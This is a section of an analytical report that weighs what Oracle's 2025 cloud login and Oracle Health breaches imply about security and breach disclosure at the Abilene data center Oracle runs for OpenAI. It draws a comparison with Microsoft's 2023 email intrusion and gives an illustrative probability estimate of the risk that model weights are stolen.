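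## What the breach suggests about Oracle as an operator

The 2025 cloud breach did not involve Abilene, but it gives OpenAI reason to worry that Oracle might protect its own systems there poorly and might be slow to tell OpenAI about a break-in. The worry about slow disclosure has better support, because one central office at Oracle handles security communications for the whole company.

### The technical argument

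The argument that Abilene is less safe than it seemed runs as follows:

1. Oracle left a customer login system open to attack through old, known flaws.
2. Oracle also runs the servers at Abilene.
3. A company's security habits carry over from one of its systems to another.
4. Abilene is therefore less safe than OpenAI would have assumed before the breach.

Oracle has acknowledged that a hacker reached two of its servers, so the main doubt is how careless it had been with the exposed login system. A company might reasonably spend less on a server it plans to retire, and the accounts of how the hacker got in come from the hacker, an unnamed source and companies that sell security services.

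*Oracle SSO, SOS*, by one of those companies, Calif, makes the neglect look worse. It names two flaws and suggests the hacker probably used one of them. A current Calif employee had helped discover both and report them to Oracle. Calif writes that Oracle took more than six months to fix the flaws and never fixed them in some discontinued products. During the same research, the discoverers broke into login.oracle.com, Oracle's main login site. Oracle therefore had good reason to check all its login servers years before 2025. Calif makes money by simulating attacks on companies, so it benefits from alarm, but its account is specific enough that Oracle could rebut it if it were wrong.

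Nobody seriously disputes that Oracle runs the servers at Abilene, but two systems with the same owner may have different staff, tools and budgets. The breach is evidence about Abilene only to the extent that Abilene shares such things with the older servers.

| What the two might share | What is known |
|---|---|
| Security leadership | Shared: the chief security officer's organization directs incident response in every business line |
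| Coordination of incidents and messages to customers | Shared: one central office handles both |
| Engineers who install security updates | Unknown, but each business line has its own incident team, which suggests some separation |
| Customer login service | Unclear: an unnamed source called the breached service "shared" but said the newer cloud was untouched |
| Oracle employees' own accounts | Unknown |
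| Server design | Different, according to Oracle |

The two shared items come from Oracle's published incident policy, which describes who is in charge and does not cover who installs updates.

Employees' accounts would be the most dangerous thing for the old servers and Abilene's management network to share. If an Oracle administrator used the same password on both, a thief could get from one to the other however well Oracle had designed the newer cloud. CISA warned about this kind of reuse in its alert.

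No public evidence shows such a link at Oracle. SecurityWeek's *Oracle Confirms Cloud Hack* reports that the hacker released a long video that seems to come from an internal Oracle meeting. If the video is genuine, the hacker obtained material belonging to Oracle's staff as well as customers' records, but those staff may not have worked on OCI.

The weakest premise is that Oracle's security habits carry over to OCI, which is a separate and newer system. The *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a US government panel called the Cyber Safety Review Board, describes part of OCI's design as good practice. OCI requires each customer to have its own pair of cryptographic keys for signing requests, so a thief who steals one customer's key can't use it to reach other customers' data. The panel relied on a meeting with Oracle for this and did not test it. The protection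 also helps less at Abilene, where one customer uses the whole campus and its keys could give access to a great deal.

Abilene also differs from a shared login service that anyone on the internet could reach. Abilene's servers are new, so little of the equipment has had time to become obsolete. The site has one known user, which controls its own operating systems.

But the old servers seem to have contained data from well after 2017, when Oracle said they were last used. Even the unnamed source who cleared the newer cloud said the stolen information was at least 16 months old, which would date the latest of it to about the end of 2023. Oracle may have misdescribed the servers, or it may have lost track of what was still sending data to them. Losing track would be more worrying for Abilene, because Oracle could not update machines there that it had forgotten about.

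The Oracle Health breach also involved neglected equipment. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Oracle Health data breach ensnares AdventHealth*, AdventHealth had switched to a competitor, Epic, in 2024. Its patients' records were still on Oracle Health's old servers when the hacker broke in in January 2025. Oracle may have had to keep the records for legal reasons, and it inherited the servers from Cerner, but by then it had owned the servers for more than two years.

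The hackers seem to have got in by different methods, but both breaches involved old equipment that Oracle was slow to retire.

That weakness will matter more at Abilene in ten years than it does today. The lease reportedly runs for 15 years, and Oracle will probably replace the chips at least once in that time. Each replacement leaves behind accounts, management controllers and approved firmware images that someone has to retire. Temporary networks from construction may already need to be retired too.

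The technical argument is therefore weak for the servers OpenAI uses every day. It is stronger for the systems around them, such as the management network, where an old account could go unnoticed and OpenAI probably can't see much of what happens.

### The disclosure argument

A separate argument concerns what Oracle would tell OpenAI:

1. Oracle denied a breach by using a narrow meaning of "Oracle Cloud".
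2. Many customers learned of the breach from the press or other outsiders.
3. OpenAI depends on Oracle for news of events it cannot see.
4. OpenAI may therefore learn late about a break-in at Abilene.

Oracle could have corrected the false report about OCI and mentioned the older servers in the same statement. Defenders of its wording can argue that the correction was right because the report would have frightened thousands of customers who had nothing to fear. SecurityWeek asked Oracle several times for more information and got no response beyond the denial.

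Oracle's March 2026 posts about Abilene were similar. They described the 4.5-gigawatt agreement but left out the expansion lease that Oracle had dropped. OpenAI already knew about the dropped lease because it had taken part in the talks, so the posts are much better evidence of how Oracle addresses the public than of how it treats OpenAI.

Oracle also spent weeks warning customers privately while avoiding the subject in public, according to The Record's *CISA warns of potential data breaches caused by legacy Oracle Cloud leak*, so its public denial does not mean that it left them uninformed. For the cloud login breach, this defense is only partly convincing, because no known private notice came before the hacker's post of 20 March. Some customers apparently first heard of the breach from reporters who asked them to check samples of the data.

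The reply is more convincing for Oracle Health. Fierce Healthcare's *Oracle Health server breach leads to hospital extortions, reports say* shows that the first press report relied on notices Oracle had already sent to hospitals, so at least some hospitals knew before the public did. Nobody has published a count of the customers who learned of either breach from outsiders, so "many" is a guess, though a reasonable one for the cloud breach.

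One hospital customer, Mosaic Life Care, had a worse experience. An unknown party contacted it and claimed to have information about its patients. Mosaic verified the claim on 29 April 2025, worked out that the files had probably come from Oracle Health and asked Oracle, which confirmed it on 2 May. Oracle wrote in its first letters to hospitals that it had known about the breach since 20 February, 68 days before Mosaic verified the files. Oracle may not have known that Mosaic's data was among the stolen files until Mosaic asked, but if so, its investigation was slow.

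The best objection to this argument is that OpenAI is a much more important customer than any hospital. It may account for nearly half of Oracle's contracted future revenue. A customer that size can demand a named contact, access to Oracle's engineers and a notification deadline that starts when Oracle first suspects a breach. If OpenAI has such terms, what happened to ordinary customers in 2025 is a poor guide to how Oracle would treat OpenAI.

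The hospitals' cases are a small test of whether being a larger customer helps in dealing with Oracle. AdventHealth, which has more than 50 hospitals, heard from Oracle in March. Methodist Le Bonheur Healthcare, which has six, heard in April, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Oracle Health data breach affects Methodist Le Bonheur Healthcare*. Neither received its list of affected patients until October. Mosaic had its list by 6 June, about five weeks after it went to Oracle already holding the stolen files.

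A larger customer may have heard sooner, but the customer that brought its own evidence got the details soonest. Three customers, out of as many as 80 affected hospitals, are too few to establish a pattern, and AdventHealth had less bargaining power because it had already switched to Epic. Still, the cases suggest that OpenAI should do its own monitoring and not rely only on its importance to Oracle.

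OpenAI's own monitoring constantly tests the links between servers, but OpenAI probably cannot see everything that Oracle's administrators do on the management network. Oracle's incident policy makes customers responsible for monitoring their own part of the cloud, and that monitoring could miss an intruder in Oracle's part. The policy also excludes physical security events, so OpenAI would need other terms to guarantee prompt notice of a theft from a data hall. If a problem began in equipment that Crusoe runs, Crusoe would probably have to tell Oracle before Oracle could tell OpenAI.

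Oracle's dependence on OpenAI could make it more or less honest. It has more to lose by admitting a serious failure to OpenAI than to a hospital, but also more to lose if OpenAI discovers that it hid one. OpenAI has skilled engineers and many other sources of information, so a long cover-up would be unlikely to succeed. A slow investigation is more likely. Oracle's standard 24-hour deadline starts only when it has confirmed a breach, and an intruder could be active for weeks before that.

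Oracle's disclosure habits seem more likely to carry over to Abilene than its technical ones. Its policy makes its Integrated Cyber Center responsible for coordinating incident response and "customer trust and security communications matters". If that office handled Oracle's messages about the breach in 2025, it would also handle them after a break-in at Abilene. But the policy is undated, and Oracle could have created the office or changed its practices since the breach.

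Even prompt notice might not prevent a theft of model weights, because a thief with a fast connection could copy them in minutes. But late notice would still do damage. If Oracle took four weeks to tell OpenAI that it suspected altered firmware, OpenAI might put its next model on the same servers in the meantime.

The argument is fairly strong for incidents that Oracle is still investigating but much weaker for confirmed ones, because OpenAI's contract probably sets a deadline and Oracle would risk losing its most important customer by missing it.

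### Microsoft's 2023 email intrusion

Microsoft also left an old signing key in service and then misinformed its customers. In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China used the stolen key to forge the digital passes that Microsoft's email service accepted as proof of identity. They read the email of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021, but it still worked two years later.

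The State Department noticed the intrusion first. It had paid extra for detailed logs and written its own alert for unusual access to mailboxes. The Commerce Department had not bought those logs, so it had to rely on Microsoft, which could not supply the full history. Customers can detect intrusions themselves, but only if the cloud company records the right events and shares them.

In September 2023, Microsoft published an explanation of how the hackers had probably obtained the key. It soon found no evidence that the file described in that explanation had contained the key. It told the Cyber Safety Review Board in November that the account was inaccurate, but did not correct it publicly until March 2024, after repeated questions. Microsoft considered the errors "not material". The board disagreed, because customers who thought the cause was known could not judge their own risk.

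| | Microsoft, 2023 | Oracle's cloud login breach, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Old item still in service | Signing key due to retire in 2021 | Login servers that Oracle called obsolete |
| Who noticed the intruder | A customer | Oracle, according to an unnamed source |
| First public statement | Acknowledged the intrusion, 25 days after the customer's report | Denied a breach of "Oracle Cloud" |
| Later correction | After six months | No public retraction known |
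| Outside review | Government board published its findings | None published |

The intrusion at Microsoft was more serious. The stolen key could open essentially any account on Microsoft's business email service, whereas no one is known to have used the Oracle credentials to enter a customer's systems. If the unnamed source is right, Oracle was also better at noticing its intruder. But Microsoft admitted the intrusion from the start, though it was wrong about the cause, while Oracle's first statement gave customers of its older services the impression that nothing had happened.

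The board recommended that cloud companies be open early in an investigation about what they know and do not know, and that they promptly correct significant errors. Oracle did neither in its public response. It almost certainly knew of the recommendations, because the board had made them a year earlier and had interviewed Oracle for the same review.

Oracle is therefore not unusual compared with Microsoft, but Microsoft is a low standard. The board called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate" and found that it lacked protections other cloud companies had, describing measures at Google and Amazon as well as Oracle's customer keys. The comparison mainly shows that OpenAI would not obviously have been safer staying with Microsoft, its exclusive cloud provider until January 2025.

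The board also recommended that every access to a customer's business data, including access by the cloud company itself, produce a log that the customer could read for at least six months. Such logs would help at Abilene, but it is not publicly known whether OpenAI gets them from Oracle.

### How much the breach should change an estimate

An example with invented numbers shows how much one episode should count. Suppose 20 out of every 100 data center operators are careless. Over some period, 30% of the careless operators and 10% of the careful ones have an episode like Oracle's. That makes 14 operators with an episode, of which 6 are careless and 8 are careful. The chance that an operator with such an episode is careless is therefore 6 in 14, or about 43%.

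The estimate has more than doubled, but the operator is still more likely to be careful than careless. The estimate depends heavily on how much more often careless operators have such episodes than careful ones. It would be 27% if they were only 1.5 times as likely to have one, and 71% if they were ten times as likely.

Microsoft, a leading company, had a similar episode, and the board concluded that it had been careless. Its case is therefore not a reason for a smaller update. If anything, it suggests that carelessness is common among large cloud companies and that 20% is too low a starting point. Starting from 40%, the same evidence would raise the probability to 67%.

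The Oracle Health breach is further evidence of carelessness, but it adds less than a completely separate episode would, because both breaches may have come from one failing, the slow retirement of old servers. Treating them as unrelated would raise the estimated probability of carelessness from 43% to 69%. If the second breach multiplied the odds of carelessness by only 1.5, the estimate would be 53%.

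These figures describe Oracle as a whole. Abilene is newer and may have different staff. If there is an even chance that the Abilene team shares the company's habits, and the original 20% applies otherwise, the estimate for Abilene based only on the cloud login breach would be about 31%.

The effect on the risk of theft is even smaller. If a careless operator had a 4% chance each year of letting someone steal model weights and a careful one had a 1% chance, the estimated risk at Abilene would rise from 1.6% to about 1.9% a year. If a theft would cost OpenAI $10 billion, that increase would add roughly $34 million a year to its expected losses. This would justify paying for a good team of auditors, but not abandoning a campus that may supply about $16 billion worth of computing a year.

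### Whether anyone has linked the breach to Stargate

OpenAI, lenders, officials and security researchers do not appear to have publicly connected the breach with Stargate. CISA's alert does not mention Stargate. Neither does Calif, although it advised anyone running Oracle's software to assume that an intruder was already inside.

Public concern about Oracle's data centers in 2026 has mostly been about money. For example, *The AI borrowing binge is back in the spotlight* (Peck, 2026) treats them as a debt risk.

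This silence is only weak evidence that the breach is irrelevant to Stargate, because lenders care mainly about whether Oracle can pay its rent, and OpenAI has good reason to keep any complaints about a supplier private.

OpenAI's conduct is slightly more informative. In July 2025, three months after Oracle's letter to customers, OpenAI agreed to take another 4.5 gigawatts of capacity from Oracle. Oracle may have answered OpenAI's questions privately, or OpenAI may have needed the capacity too much to wait for better answers. Money and control over the design are enough to explain OpenAI's later decision to lease directly from SB Energy, so that decision does not show that OpenAI had lost confidence in Oracle's security.
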